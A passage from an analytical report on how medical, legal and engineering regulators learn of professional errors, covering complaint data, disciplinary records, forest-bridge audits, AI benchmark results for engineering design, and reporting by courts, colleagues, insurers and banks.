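AI clearly helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group performed significantly better or worse afterwards than before. For the experienced doctors the odds ratio was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12), so a lasting fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 is unlikely, but a smaller one is still possible. Both results may be right, because the Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using the software. If so, the Polish study is the better guide to how doctors perform on a day when the software fails.

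If the Polish drop is real, about one patient in 17 went home with an adenoma that the same doctors would have found if the examination had taken place a few months earlier, and had no way of knowing. The harm is probably smaller than that sounds, because most adenomas never become cancer and the number of advanced ones that the doctors found per examination did not change. Those that do become cancer usually take years, and by then a patient would have little reason to suspect the doctor's reliance on software.

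The doctor could hardly detect the decline either. Each of the 19 doctors performed about 42 of the examinations before the software arrived and 34 afterwards. A reviewer would need more than 800 examinations from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size in one doctor's results. A complaint about one missed growth could not show such a decline. In most cases the decline would not involve misuse, since doctors who follow the rules for the software can still get worse at working without it.

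### Why regulators sanction doctors

Much of what regulators punish has little to do with the quality of treatment. Katie Elkin and colleagues (2011) studied tribunal cases against doctors in Australia and New Zealand, and Asim Alam and colleagues (2011) studied disciplined doctors in Canada. The Texas Medical Board (2026) reports more recent cases from a single meeting on March 27. The last row of the table comes from *Classifying Patient Complaints Using Artificial Intelligence–Powered Large Language Models*, which covers complaints made to seven public clinics in Singapore rather than to a regulator.

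| | Number | Share about clinical care |
|---|---|---|
| Australia and New Zealand, tribunal cases, 2000–2009 | 485 | 20% |
| Canada, disciplined doctors, 2000–2009 | 606 | 19% |
| Texas, doctors disciplined at one meeting, 2026 | 19 | 47% |
| Singapore, complaints to clinics, 2021 | 1,816 | 17.5% |

In Australia and New Zealand, sexual misconduct (24%) and unlawful or unethical prescribing (21%) were each more common than poor care. In 78% of the cases, the tribunal mentioned no physical or mental harm to a patient. The Texas share is much higher, but 19 doctors are too few to support a firm conclusion. State boards also settle many milder cases by agreement, while tribunals hear mostly serious ones.

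In the Singapore figures, patients seldom complained about mistakes in treatment. Of the 318 clinical complaints, 113 were about safety, a category that covers errors and incidents. That is about 7 safety complaints for every 100,000 visits. Only one of the 1,816 total complaints involved major harm.

Medical boards often act on facts that somebody else has already established. The North Carolina Medical Board publishes a cause for each of its actions. Its report for May and June 2026 includes a doctor with felony convictions for sexual exploitation of a minor. The March and April report includes a case in which a nurse said that a doctor was acting erratically and might be drunk. A physician assistant in the January and February report had pleaded guilty to assault in August 2024 and was reprimanded that November because of a 2022 order from Virginia's board. Judges similarly establish facts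 for the regulators of lawyers when they rule on fabricated citations, but nobody routinely produces such findings about AI-drafted notes.

Boards do punish careless paperwork when they can prove it. In June 2026 the Massachusetts Board of Medicine (2026) reprimanded a neurologist who admitted not making legally required checks of the state's prescription database over a four-year period. It reprimanded another doctor for failing to record some of a patient's sessions and destroying older notes. A duty to check a database is easier to enforce than a duty to read a draft, because a database can log each search.

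In Britain, the General Medical Council (GMC) can act on deficient professional performance as well as misconduct, but it needs evidence of a pattern of poor work, which one patient's complaint rarely reveals.

### The few doctors who attract most complaints

If careless doctors attract repeated complaints, a regulator could find them without searching. Marie Bismark, who led the New Zealand complaint study, tested this with colleagues in 2013 on 18,907 formal complaints against 11,148 Australian doctors between 2000 and 2011. They found that 3% of the country's doctors accounted for 49% of the complaints, and 1% accounted for a quarter. The more complaints a doctor had, the more likely another one was. The risk of a further complaint within two years was below 10% for some doctors and above 80% for others.

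Some of that concentration is luck. If the same complaints had been spread at random across about 70,000 doctors, roughly the size of the Australian profession in those years, the 3% with the most complaints would have received about a quarter of them. The real share was twice as high, so doctors differ in how likely they are to attract complaints. Matthew Spittal and colleagues later combined specialty, sex and complaint history into a risk score. A doctor who went on to receive another complaint had a higher score than one who did not about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

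A regulator can use such figures to decide which doctors to contact first. But the figures predict complaints, which depend on a doctor's manner and specialty as well as on mistakes. A charming doctor who signs notes without reading them may have fewer complaints than an abrupt one who checks every line.

AI scribes could widen that gap. A geriatrician in Ontario told JMIR that a scribe let the doctor look up from the laptop, make eye contact and show patients that somebody was listening. Problems with listening, communication or respect made up 23% of the Singapore complaints, more than clinical problems. If scribes make doctors more attentive but their notes less accurate, complaints could fall while errors rise. Past complaints are also a poor guide to who will misuse a new tool, since a doctor may have worked carefully for 20 years before using it.

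### Complaints about doctors' use of AI

As of late 2026, no medical regulator seems to have published a decision disciplining a doctor for relying on an AI tool's output. The main official count is the GMC's, with eight AI-related complaints in 2025 and six in the first half of 2026. Far more cases involve lawyers, but almost all of those began in court.

The closest thing to an AI scribe case is a lawsuit, *Saucedo v Sharp HealthCare*, described in *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy*. A patient alleges that a scribe recorded confidential consultations and sent them to an outside company without proper consent, and that the clinical notes wrongly said patients had agreed. The defendant is a San Diego health system, not a doctor, and the case is about privacy, not treatment. But it shows that patients can discover a false line in a note when it concerns something they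 know about.

Verified cases of harm are also scarce. *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* examined online discussions of scribe failures and found many worries but no independently verified harm to a patient. Doctors may be catching most of the dangerous errors, and the Davis figures are consistent with that for the great majority of notes. But online posts are a poor place to look for verified harm, because the people who write them usually haven't investigated anything.

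As with solicitors, some AI errors may already be in the disciplinary record as something else, such as poor record-keeping or unsafe prescribing. Such cases are expensive to pursue. In March 2026 the Medical Board of California reprimanded a doctor, ordered a course in record-keeping and charged the doctor $49,686.50 for its investigation, according to the Maryland Board of Physicians' *In the Matter of Mustafa Ali, M.D.* Maryland, where the doctor was also licensed, then opened its own case because of California's order.

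## Engineers: errors that can lie hidden for years

An engineer's mistake may affect nobody until a flood, a heavy crowd or years of corrosion strain the structure, and it can then harm many people at once. A doctor's mistake usually affects one patient, often within months. Engineering designs go through more checks than clinical notes do before anyone relies on them, but most of those checks don't repeat the engineer's calculations.

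### How engineers certify their work

A licensed engineer certifies a drawing or report with a seal, a stamp (now often electronic) showing the engineer's name and licence number. The seal means that the engineer prepared the work or directed the people who did, and accepts responsibility for it. Engineers seal inspections as well as designs. Canadian Lawyer's *Kovacik v The Association of Engineers and Geoscientists* describes an engineer whom British Columbia's regulator found guilty of unprofessional conduct for sealing a report that recommended some steel parts for service before their weld repairs were finished.

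For many buildings in British Columbia, the engineer also signs a letter of assurance, promising that the design meets the building code and to check the construction. Local officials then review the plans before granting a permit. Some large cities employ engineers who recalculate parts of a design, but many smaller places rely mainly on the seal.

During construction, inspectors compare the building with the drawings. If a drawing shows 12 steel bars in a beam and the inspector counts 12, the beam passes, even if it needed 16. Once the builder pours the concrete, nobody can count the bars by eye.

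A rental tower near Victoria received an occupancy permit despite structural problems. Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Danbrook One* (2022) describes how the regulator, while investigating the tower's engineer, told the city that parts of the structure might not meet the building code. The city ordered an independent review, which confirmed the problem, and revoked the permit in December 2019. The engineer admitted unprofessional conduct in May 2022 and lost the right to practise. Tenants can hardly complain about a weak column if they have no way of recognising one.

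### Why a design error can stay hidden

Building codes require structures to carry more than they normally will, and this reserve can hide mistakes. Suppose a beam should carry 1.5 times its expected load, but a calculation error makes it a quarter weaker. It can still carry 12.5% more than the expected load, so it will seem sound until the load exceeds that.

Some loads are also very rare. Engineers often design bridges for a "100-year flood", one with a 1% chance of happening in any given year. The chance of at least one such flood in *n* years is 1 − 0.99^*n*, which is about 3% over three years, 10% over ten and 39% over fifty. A bridge too low for that flood will therefore probably look fine for decades.

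In 1981 two crowded walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed and killed 114 people. The engineers had approved a change to the walkways' support rods that doubled the load on a connection, and nobody had recalculated that load. The error went unnoticed for the year the hotel was open, until the collapse revealed it. Missouri later revoked the licences of two engineers.

Other errors show at once. In September 2018 a new bridge in rural Saskatchewan collapsed hours after it opened, injuring no one, according to Mondaq's *Saskatchewan engineer suspended for designing a highway bridge that collapsed*. APEGS, the province's engineering regulator, found that the engineer had designed the foundations without a site-specific analysis of the ground, according to its notice *Saskatchewan Engineer is Prohibited from Practicing and Given Further Orders* (2023). It also found that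 the engineer's designs for five other bridges were too weak for the minimum loads in the code. The notice mentions no failure at those five. A separate complaint brought them to the regulator, according to Discover Weyburn's *Engineer responsible for bridge designs in southeast faces discipline*. The final order, an 18-month suspension with a five-year ban on bridge work, came almost five years after the collapse.

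Cases without a collapse can take as long or longer. Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Discipline notice* (2026) reports that a British Columbia engineer who designed a steel building in 2022 agreed to a penalty in June 2026. In 2025, the regulator suspended two engineers over house designs that dated from 2017 to 2020 in one case and 2018 to 2020 in the other. An engineer hired around 2016 to design a retaining wall accepted the cancellation of their registration in February 2025 (Prince George Citizen's *Engineer's registration cancelled over Prince George retaining wall*). ConstructConnect reports that a 2014 complaint started the investigation of a 40-storey tower designed in 2013. The order in that case is dated March 2019.

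### What engineering boards punish

Maryland Department of Labor's *Disciplinary Actions* lists 67 actions by the state's board for professional engineers from May 2012 to January 2024. Sorted by the main reason given, they look like this:

| Reason for the action | Number |
|---|---|
| Failure to meet continuing training requirements | 49 |
| Working or using the title with a lapsed licence | 6 |
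| Practising without a licence or permit | 4 |
| Misusing another engineer's stamp or licence number | 3 |
| Gross negligence | 1 |
| Other or unclear | 4 |

Almost three-quarters of the actions were for missed training, and only one clearly concerned the quality of an engineer's work. A board can establish missed training or a lapsed licence largely from its own records, but to prove that a design is defective it needs the drawings, the calculations and another engineer to review them.

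British Columbia's published orders are very different. At least seven of the 15 orders from 2025 in Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Discipline Hearings & Notices* concerned technical work. They include the retaining wall and the two houses, a flood report by an engineer without the necessary training (Pique Newsmagazine's *B.C. civil engineer sanctioned over flawed flood hazard report*), and a landslide assessment with too little fieldwork (KamloopsBCNow's *BC engineer suspended for 6 months after landslide risk assessment*). Two more have titles that refer to structural design and sewerage systems. Another order punished an engineer who kept calling a colleague after their employer had forbidden it (Canadian HR Reporter's *Former B.C. engineer faces $27,000 in penalties following workplace misconduct*).

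British Columbia's list is incomplete because the regulator moves most orders to an archive once the engineer has met all the conditions. The difference from Maryland probably reflects what each regulator treats and publishes as discipline more than the quality of its engineers. Neither list can show how many defective designs went unreported. Estimating that number requires inspecting structures that have drawn no complaint.

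### The forest bridges of British Columbia

The Forest Practices Board, an independent watchdog for forestry in British Columbia, did this for bridges used by logging trucks. It doesn't license engineers or foresters. In six audits over three years, its staff assessed 70 new bridges and found seven that seriously broke the rules. The board and a joint committee of the two professions' regulators then decided to look further.

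The Forest Practices Board's *Bridge Planning, Design and Construction* (2014) covers all 216 bridges built since January 2010 in five of the province's forest districts. The investigators asked the builders for their plans, and teams of one forester and one engineer visited the bridges in summer and autumn 2013. The five districts were not a random sample of the province, but the board considered them a reasonable one. Because the teams looked at every new bridge in those districts, the results did not depend on who had complained.

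| Finding | Bridges | Share of 216 |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously unsafe | 19 | 9% |
| Serious safety concerns | 13 | 6% |
| Incomplete or missing plans | 87 | 40% |
| Design did not consider the expected peak flow of water | 78 | 36% |
| No professional sign-off | 74 | 34% |

A bridge could have several of these problems. The sign-off is a crossing assurance statement, in which an engineer or forester confirms that the builder generally followed the plans. The board sometimes gives the number of bridges without a statement as 73 instead of 74, because one was still under construction.

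A trained person could easily see many of the faults. Some foundations stood in the stream channel, where water had washed the ground from under them. On one bridge, the logs meant to stop a truck from driving off the edge were not attached to the deck. The teams had complete plans for only 60% of the bridges, so they could not have checked every calculation, and the count of 32 unsafe or doubtful bridges may be too low.

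An extreme rainstorm hit the Rocky Mountain district in June 2013, shortly before or during the visits, and helped erode supports and cause foundation failures. Only 71% of the bridges there were safe and sound, compared with 85% to 92% in the other districts. Some of the damaged bridges might have passed an inspection a month earlier. Even in the districts without such a storm, roughly one new bridge in ten was unsafe or doubtful.

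On the day the report came out, the regulators of engineers and foresters promised to use their disciplinary systems where appropriate, according to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *B.C. engineers investigate after scathing report on forestry roads* (2014). In October 2014 ABCFP and APEGBC (2014), as the regulators were then known, told the board that they had sent the relevant files for investigation "through the regular complaint process". They had also revised their guidelines, planned training, and focused some practice reviews on bridges.

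Their letter reports no sanctions, and neither does the list of responses in the Forest Practices Board's *Follow-up Investigation of Bridge Planning, Design and Construction* (2020). Some engineers or foresters may have faced discipline later or in private. Where a company had built a bridge without hiring a professional, the regulators had no licence to take away and could only write to the company.

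In the one clear later case involving forest bridges, the engineering regulator suspended an engineer for eight months in October 2024, partly for signing assurance statements for two bridges that were neither fully resting on their log supports nor fastened to them (Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Discipline Notice*). The bridges were in the Coast Mountains district, which was not among the five in the investigation. The case shows that a sign-off can be wrong, so some of the 142 bridges that had one in 2013 may also have had problems.

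The bridges seem to have improved even without visible discipline. In 2019 the board examined 269 bridges built since January 2017 in five other districts. It found four unsafe and had significant concerns about nine more, 5% in total, compared with 15% before. Different districts and calmer weather may explain part of the fall. But large safety problems had become rarer in districts that the first investigation had not visited, which suggests that the publicity, training and new guidelines worked. Still, 29 bridges had neither of the two sign-offs that the guidelines by then required.

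### The Elliot Lake mall

The bridge teams found problems that nobody had acted on. The roof of the Algo Centre Mall in Elliot Lake, a small town in northern Ontario, had leaked since the mall opened around 1980. People complained for years about the leaks, but not about the engineers. Salty water corroded a welded joint between a beam and a column, and on 23 June 2012 part of the rooftop car park fell into the mall and killed two women.

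Engineers visited the building several times over those three decades, but none of the visits led the owners to make it safe. About ten weeks before the collapse, an engineer inspected the mall by eye and judged it structurally sound. The engineer was unlicensed at the time because of misconduct in unrelated work, and a licensed colleague also signed the report. A court later acquitted the inspecting engineer of criminal negligence.

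The public inquiry, led by Commissioner Paul Bélanger, concluded in October 2014 that people had failed more than materials had. Shoppers and tenants could see the water but could not know that a particular joint was rusting through. The engineers who could have connected the two worked for the owners, and owners have little reason to report an engineer for a reassuring inspection.

Professional Engineers Ontario, the province's regulator, opened its own investigations only after the collapse. The inquiry endorsed almost all of the regulator's 11 recommendations, including a performance standard for inspecting existing buildings, structural reports sealed by certified specialists, and more published information about disciplined engineers (Professional Engineers Ontario, *GLP Notes 13.1*, 2015). The commissioner also wanted owners to release documents about a building's condition to building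 officials and potential buyers on request, and the regulator to introduce compulsory continuing education by March 2016. Ontario did not make continuing education compulsory until 2023.

Most of these measures are meant to improve inspections. Releasing documents could also help someone outside the owner's circle notice a bad inspection, because an official who receives two reports on the same building can compare them. That comparison would be more useful if an engineer had used an AI tool that drafts reassuring reports, unless both engineers had used it.

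### How often AI gets designs wrong

AI models have become good at reading engineering drawings but are still poor at changing them. *CivilCADBench* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on real bridge and tunnel drawings. The best, GPT-6 Astra, answered 93% of questions about single sheets correctly. In 19 design tasks, each model had to revise a finished sheet to fit a new dimension, such as a wider slab. The two best models got only 48% and 49% of the changed values right.

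In one task, GPT-6 Astra listed a reinforcing bar as 7,902 mm long instead of 8,712 mm and failed to update another bar, so every total in the schedule was wrong. Counts depend on widths and spacings, and totals depend on counts, so an early mistake causes later ones. Both models would have scored higher overall by returning the old sheet unchanged. The benchmark compares the sheets with the original designers' files and doesn't test whether a structure would stand up, so a wrong value isn't necessarily dangerous.

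Results on other engineering work are no better. In *EngiWorld* (2026), all seven models scored zero on 129 of 306 tasks in professional engineering software. On tasks that asked for an optimised design, 169 of 231 attempts scored zero, mostly because the designs failed basic feasibility checks. These tasks include circuit boards and sculpted surfaces, so the rates are weak evidence about buildings. Failed feasibility checks are relatively safe failures, because the software can reject the design before an engineer seals it.

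Plausible answers are more dangerous. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) describes a test of 14 models on pairs of structural problems, one sound and one made impossible by a flaw. Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, pointed out the flaw in eight of the problems it got wrong, but still gave numbers in five of them. One was the force remaining in a structure under a load that would already have brought it down. The newer models did not give such numbers. An engineer who reads only the final figure could miss the warning a few lines above it.

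Outside checking makes AI-generated designs much more likely to meet the building code. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI system on 44 design cases involving beams, trusses and frames. The system alone met the code in 56.8% of them. Compliance rose to 98.6% when the system was connected to software that calculated the forces, listed each breach of the code and sent the design back for repair. The choice of language model made no detectable difference. The software checks limits such as stress and deflection, so a design based on a wrong assumption about the soil could still pass.

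All of these tests measure what the models do without an engineer, and newer models will probably do better. They show that an engineer can't safely seal an unchecked AI design, but not how often engineers seal one.

### The ethics case and who found the errors

In the NSPE ethics board's hypothetical case about groundwater plans, the client discovers that safety features are missing and notices that the AI-assisted report reads as though two people wrote it. The client understands engineering plans well enough to reject these, but only tells the engineer to revise them. Nobody reports the engineer, even though the client knows who made the error. A homeowner would probably hand the same plans to a builder.

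The engineer had turned to AI partly because a mentor who used to review the drafts had retired. The software therefore did some of the drafting and also replaced a person who might have caught the errors. The board compared AI to an engineering intern, whose supervisor must set limits for the work, question the results and understand them before accepting them. It had taken a similar view of computer-aided drafting in 1990, when it decided that engineers could seal such drawings if they had prepared them or directed the work.

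### Why no engineer seems to have faced discipline over AI

No engineering regulator seems to have published a decision disciplining an engineer for misusing AI. The closest parallel is a 2016 order, published by Engineers and Geoscientists BC (2019), against an engineer who admitted sealing drawings for two steel frames meant to support roof repairs at a pulp mill. A trainee had helped prepare the drawings and calculations, which the engineer was not qualified to check. The frames were unstable as designed, whatever the conditions on site. The regulator fined the engineer $5,000, barred them from most structural engineering and required another engineer to review the rest of their structural work for at least a year.

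If software had produced those calculations instead of a trainee, the regulator could have brought almost the same charges. It needed to prove that the drawings were bad and that the engineer could not have reviewed them properly, regardless of who or what drafted them. As in law and medicine, some AI errors may therefore already be recorded as ordinary bad work.

One explanation for the absence of cases is that misuse is rare. In the American survey, only a minority of the structural engineers used AI tools at least weekly. Most structural designs also go through conventional analysis software, and an engineer using models that fail as often as those in the benchmarks would soon learn not to trust them with a whole design. Engineers probably rarely seal a complete, unchecked AI design for a building.

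The other explanation is that misuse happens but nobody has noticed it yet. In the British Columbia design cases with known dates, the sanction came four to nine years after the work. At that pace, an engineer who sealed a bad AI design in 2025 would be sanctioned between 2029 and 2034, and only if somebody noticed. By comparison, the false citations in the Cleveland and Toronto cases were discovered within weeks or months.

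The absence of cases by late 2026 is therefore almost no evidence that engineers use AI carefully, since we would expect much the same even if they were careless. Engineers seem more likely to commit smaller lapses than to seal whole designs unread. An engineer might accept an AI-edited bar schedule after a quick look, or sign an inspection report whose reassuring wording came from the software. Neither lapse would necessarily weaken a structure enough for anyone to notice.

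## Reports from courts, colleagues, banks and insurers

Judges read lawyers' briefs, doctors take over one another's patients, and insurers pay for mistakes, so they may all see errors that clients miss. If they reliably reported those errors to regulators, complaint-triggered enforcement could work even where clients notice almost nothing. Most of them rarely report, often because they have something to lose by it. Banks are the main exception, because some states require them to report every overdraft on a lawyer's client account.

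### Judges and other lawyers

The Attorney Registration and Disciplinary Commission (ARDC) regulates lawyers in Illinois and records who prompted each investigation. These are some of the sources in the ARDC's *2025 Annual Report*:

| Source | Investigations in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clients and former clients | 2,909 | 50.3% |
| Opposing parties | 1,406 | 24.3% |
| Opposing lawyers | 148 | 2.6% |
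| Lawyers reporting themselves | 51 | 0.9% |
| Judges and tribunals | 35 | 0.6% |
| The lawyer's own firm or employer | 22 | 0.4% |

Judges prompted only 35 investigations in a state with almost 97,000 registered lawyers. They see only work that reaches a court, and most American judges seem not to refer lawyers for discipline even when they find fabricated citations.

Opposing lawyers can recognise bad legal work, but they have little to gain by reporting it once they have used it to win. Illinois lawyers must report another lawyer they know has committed a crime or acted dishonestly, and in 1988 the state's highest court suspended a lawyer for a year for failing to do so. The duty does not cover carelessness, so a lawyer who discovers that an opponent never read an AI-drafted brief need not report it unless the opponent also lied. Most other states have a broader duty that covers any breach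 raising a substantial question about a lawyer's honesty or fitness to practise. Even there, lawyers generally need a client's consent to reveal confidential information.

When lawyers do report misconduct, their reports lead to formal charges more often than other people's. In Illinois between 2010 and 2025, about 9% of lawyers' reports led to charges, compared with about 2% of everyone else's. Lawyers filed 9.5% of the grievances but 35% of those that a review panel turned into formal charges. Lawyers probably provide better evidence, and the duty to report steers them towards serious cases.

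A lawyer's own firm can see the most, including early drafts and perhaps the AI tool's logs. But a firm that reports its own lawyer invites a negligence claim and questions about who supervised the work.

### Doctors who know about an incompetent colleague

The American Medical Association says doctors have an ethical obligation to report incompetent colleagues, and many states require doctors to report colleagues whose drinking, drug use or illness makes them unsafe. *Physicians' Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences* (DesRoches, Rao and colleagues, 2010) surveyed 1,891 American doctors in 2009. Only 64% completely agreed that doctors should report every significantly impaired or incompetent colleague. In the previous three years, 17% had direct personal knowledge of such a colleague at their own workplace, and 67% of those doctors said they had reported the most recent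 one.

That rate is far higher than the 17% of harmed British patients who complained formally. But doctors in the survey could count a report to their own hospital or clinic, so the licensing board may never have heard about many of these cases. The question also covered alcoholism and drug use, which colleagues can notice more easily than a doctor signing notes without reading them.

Among doctors who knew of a problem, 76% of those in hospitals reported it, compared with 44% of those in practices with one or two doctors. Some doctors had at some point not reported a problem because they thought somebody else was dealing with it (19%), expected nothing to happen (15%) or feared retribution (12%).

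Doctors also worry about unfair reports. In *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation and the Weaponization of Anonymous Reporting*, a survey of about 120 doctors, 62% said hospitals applied their process for closer review inconsistently, and some described sham investigations. The survey is small and may have attracted doctors with grievances, but fear of sham investigations could discourage reporting even if they are rare.

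Other staff may see problems too. In the Dutch survey *Dealing with professional misconduct by colleagues in home care*, 42% of nursing staff had noticed or suspected misconduct by another health worker within a year, and more than half of those cases involved substandard care. Only 11% of the staff who had seen a problem said it concerned a doctor.

A colleague who finds a wrong dose in an AI-drafted note will probably just correct it. They would need to see several such notes to suspect a habit, but in a large clinic a different person may see each one.

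### What doctors and patients reported in one emergency department

One Boston hospital made reporting easy by letting doctors flag a case through a short online form. *Use of Physician Concerns and Patient Complaints as Quality Assurance Markers* (Gurley, Wolfe and colleagues, 2016) examined 383,419 visits to its emergency department between 2008 and 2014. Doctors who had not treated the patient reviewed each report, and a committee of 20 doctors and nurses decided whether there had been an error.

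| | Doctors' concerns | Patients' complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Reports reviewed | 537 | 33 |
| Preventable errors that harmed a patient | 14 (2.6%) | 3 (9.1%) |
| Errors that caused no harm | 65 (12.1%) | 3 (9.1%) |

Doctors' concerns uncovered 14 of the 17 preventable harms and 65 of the 68 errors without harm. The second figure is encouraging for catching AI scribes' mistakes. If a scribe omits an allergy and the next doctor notices in time, the error causes no harm and the patient may never hear of it.

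A patient's complaint was more likely than a doctor's concern to reveal a preventable harm, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.069). Before the review, an evaluator removed patients' complaints about matters such as billing, waiting times and communication, so the figures understate how often patients complained and overstate the share of their complaints that revealed a preventable harm. The study covers one hospital and cannot show how many errors nobody reported. Gurley and colleagues cite earlier research in which doctors' complaints accounted for 22.6% of the errors identified in emergency care.

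The hospital's computer also searched the records every night for warning signs that no one had to report, such as a patient who returned within 72 hours and had to be admitted. Reviewers found an error without harm in 10.2% of those return visits and an injury from medical care, preventable or not, in 8.6%. These rates are close to those from doctors' reports.

The committee could pass its findings up through the hospital and, in some cases, to the medical board. A licensing body therefore depends on the hospital's willingness to share what its doctors find.

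### Hospitals' reports to licensing bodies

American hospitals must report some of these problems to the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB), a federal database that hospitals and licensing boards can consult. Under NPDB guidance, they must report restrictions on a doctor's right to work at the hospital that last more than 30 days and stem from incompetence or misconduct that could harm patients.

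Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, found that almost half of American hospitals had never made such a report by December 2007, 17 years after the database opened. The government had expected 5,000 reports a year and the health care industry 10,000, but hospitals made far fewer. In Texas, only 238 of 662 hospitals had ever reported a doctor, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Two-thirds of Texas hospitals have never reported problematic physicians*.

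A small hospital that files no reports may have had nothing to report. But Singh, in *National Practitioner Data Bank*, found that reporting varied not only with a hospital's size but also with its location and how it makes decisions, and the number of bad doctors doesn't explain those last two differences as easily. Hospitals must now attest every two years that they have made all required reports, according to the NPDB.

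In the year to June 2025, California's medical board received 143 reports under the state's rules on hospital peer review, up from 93 (Hooper Lundy's *Highlights from the Medical Board of California 2024-2025 Annual Report*), and 9,707 complaints (Medical Board of California, 2025). The board closed 1,439 complaints because the complainant did not respond, a problem that is less likely when a hospital has already investigated and kept the records.

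Hospitals can easily stay below the 30-day threshold and avoid a report by suspending a doctor for a month, or by requiring training without restricting the doctor's work. Training is also a sensible response to a doctor who has been careless with an AI scribe, so even a hospital that follows the rules would usually have nothing to report. Doctors who work only in private clinics may have no hospital overseeing them.

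Licensing boards also share information unevenly. They can send disciplinary records to a database run by the Federation of State Medical Boards, which alerts other states where the doctor holds a licence. However, *What Can State Medical Boards Do to Effectively Address Serious Ethical Violations?* notes that some boards update it less often than others. Some boards also lack the staff to act on warnings they already have. Teegardin, Robbins and Quinton (2026) found in *Underfunded Georgia medical board does little to stop doctors* that the state's board could not keep up with complaints or with doctors who had several malpractice payouts.

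### Insurers' claims data

An insurer covers many professionals, often in several states, so it could notice that the same AI tool led to a series of similar claims. It may also learn of a mistake before the client does, because professional liability policies usually require policyholders to disclose errors that might lead to a claim. But insurers want policyholders to be frank with them, and volunteering this information to a regulator would discourage that.

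American malpractice insurers must report certain payments to the NPDB. According to *The Anatomy of a Malpractice Lawsuit*, the duty applies when an organisation pays on behalf of an individual practitioner to settle a written demand for money over their care. A settlement in the name of a hospital alone therefore produces no report on the doctor. *National Practitioner Data Bank malpractice payment reports related to surgical never events* found that payments for a group of serious surgical errors reached the database a median of three years after the event. With a similar delay, an AI scribe's mistake in 2025 would appear in 2028, perhaps recorded as an ordinary medication error.

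California's rule for lawyers is broader because insurers must tell the State Bar about malpractice claims even if they have not paid them. The rule still misses clients who never file a claim. In medicine, only 1.5% of New York patients injured by negligence filed one.

Insurers know nothing about lawyers without a policy. In Illinois, 36% of solo practitioners lacked malpractice insurance in 2025, compared with 4% of lawyers at firms of more than 100. Half of the firms and offices in Pfefferkorn's study of AI-tainted filings were solo practices, so insurers may miss many of the lawyers most often caught with fabricated citations. Some uninsured solo practitioners told the ARDC that their kind of work carried little risk.

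### Confidential reports about structures

Since 2005, British engineers have been able to report structural problems confidentially to a scheme now called Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures (CROSS). Its staff remove the names of people and projects, experts add comments, and the scheme publishes the result for other engineers to learn from. Engineers who fear retribution can therefore report a colleague's mistake, or their own, even if no structure has collapsed.

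Such a scheme suits errors that many offices share. In 2019, after planks of lightweight concrete had failed in a school roof, a committee linked to the scheme warned owners about the material. An AI tool that put the same mistake into drawings at dozens of firms would suit a similar warning. A warning alone may not be enough, since it was 2023 before the government told more than 100 English schools and colleges to close buildings containing the concrete.

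Confidentiality also prevents the scheme from supplying cases for discipline. Somebody has to notice an error before it can be reported. An engineer who sealed a drawing without checking it is unlikely to notice, but a contractor or a second engineer might.

England also requires the people responsible for residential towers and some other tall buildings to tell the Building Safety Regulator about structural or fire risks that could kill or seriously injure a significant number of people. Engineering boards often have less information. The Massachusetts Board of Registration of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors can open a case after a written complaint or on its own initiative, but its enforcement rules, *250 CMR 7.00*, do not require courts, insurers or building officials to report anything to it.

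### Why overdraft notices work

In New Jersey, a bank that wants to hold lawyers' client money must sign an agreement with the state's Supreme Court to report every overdraft on a client account and every payment presented against insufficient funds. The bank doesn't have to judge which ones to report. After a report, the state's Office of Attorney Ethics asks the lawyer for a documented explanation and, usually, three months of account records.

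The office received 184 notices in 2024. It closed 131 after receiving a reasonable explanation and investigated the other 53. Fourteen lawyers were disciplined that year for overdrafts, some of which probably occurred in earlier years. Eight of the 14 received a public reprimand and one was disbarred. Since 1985 the programme has led to discipline for 295 lawyers, 116 of whom lost their licences.

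The notices work because an overdraft is a defined event that a bank's computer can detect. The bank gains little by protecting the lawyer, and it could lose the right to hold client accounts if it broke the agreement. It also has no discretion over reporting, so nobody at the bank has to decide whether the lawyer did something wrong. A hospital, by contrast, judges its own doctor and chooses the penalty, and so decides whether it has anything to report.

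Overdraft notices produce many false alarms. Bank errors caused about a third of the overdraft cases that New Jersey closed without further action. Illinois has a similar rule, and only 60 of its 3,822 overdraft investigations since 2012 (1.6%) have led to formal discipline. That is no better than the rate for ordinary grievances in the state, about 2.5% of which led to formal charges between 2010 and 2025. The notices are still valuable because clients rarely learn that an account ran short, and because a regulator can check the lawyer's explanation against a few months of bank records.

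Banks' overdraft reports can also miss a lawyer who takes one client's money and replaces it with the next client's deposit, because the lawyer may never overdraw the account. This is one reason New Jersey also audits accounts at random.

### What could serve as an overdraft notice for AI misuse

A court order finding that a lawyer cited a non-existent case is the closest equivalent. Court clerks could send every such order to the lawyer's licensing body, whatever penalty the judge chose. California courts must already notify the State Bar of most sanctions of $1,000 or more, and lawyers must report such sanctions themselves. These rules don't cover a warning or a $500 penalty.

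Regulators could easily handle the volume. Charlotin's database recorded 256 American cases involving lawyers in 2026 by late July, a rate of about 450 a year, or nine per state, compared with New Jersey's 184 overdraft notices. Some courts don't publish their decisions, so the real number would be higher. A regulator that received every order could also spot repeat offenders.

Judges, unlike banks, could still choose whether to make a finding, and some might avoid making one if they knew it would automatically go to the regulator. If a lawyer withdrew a false citation within California's 21-day grace period, there might also be no order to send. The signal would miss most misreadings of real cases and would not cover contracts, wills or private advice.

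The software could record how often doctors correct AI-drafted notes. In the trial at the University of California, Davis, about a third of the rated drafts had a problem. At that rate, about 67 of 200 drafts would have a problem, and a doctor who signed all 200 but edited only 10 would have left at least 57 of those 67 unchanged. Some would be trivial, but a regulator would have good reason to look at that doctor's notes.

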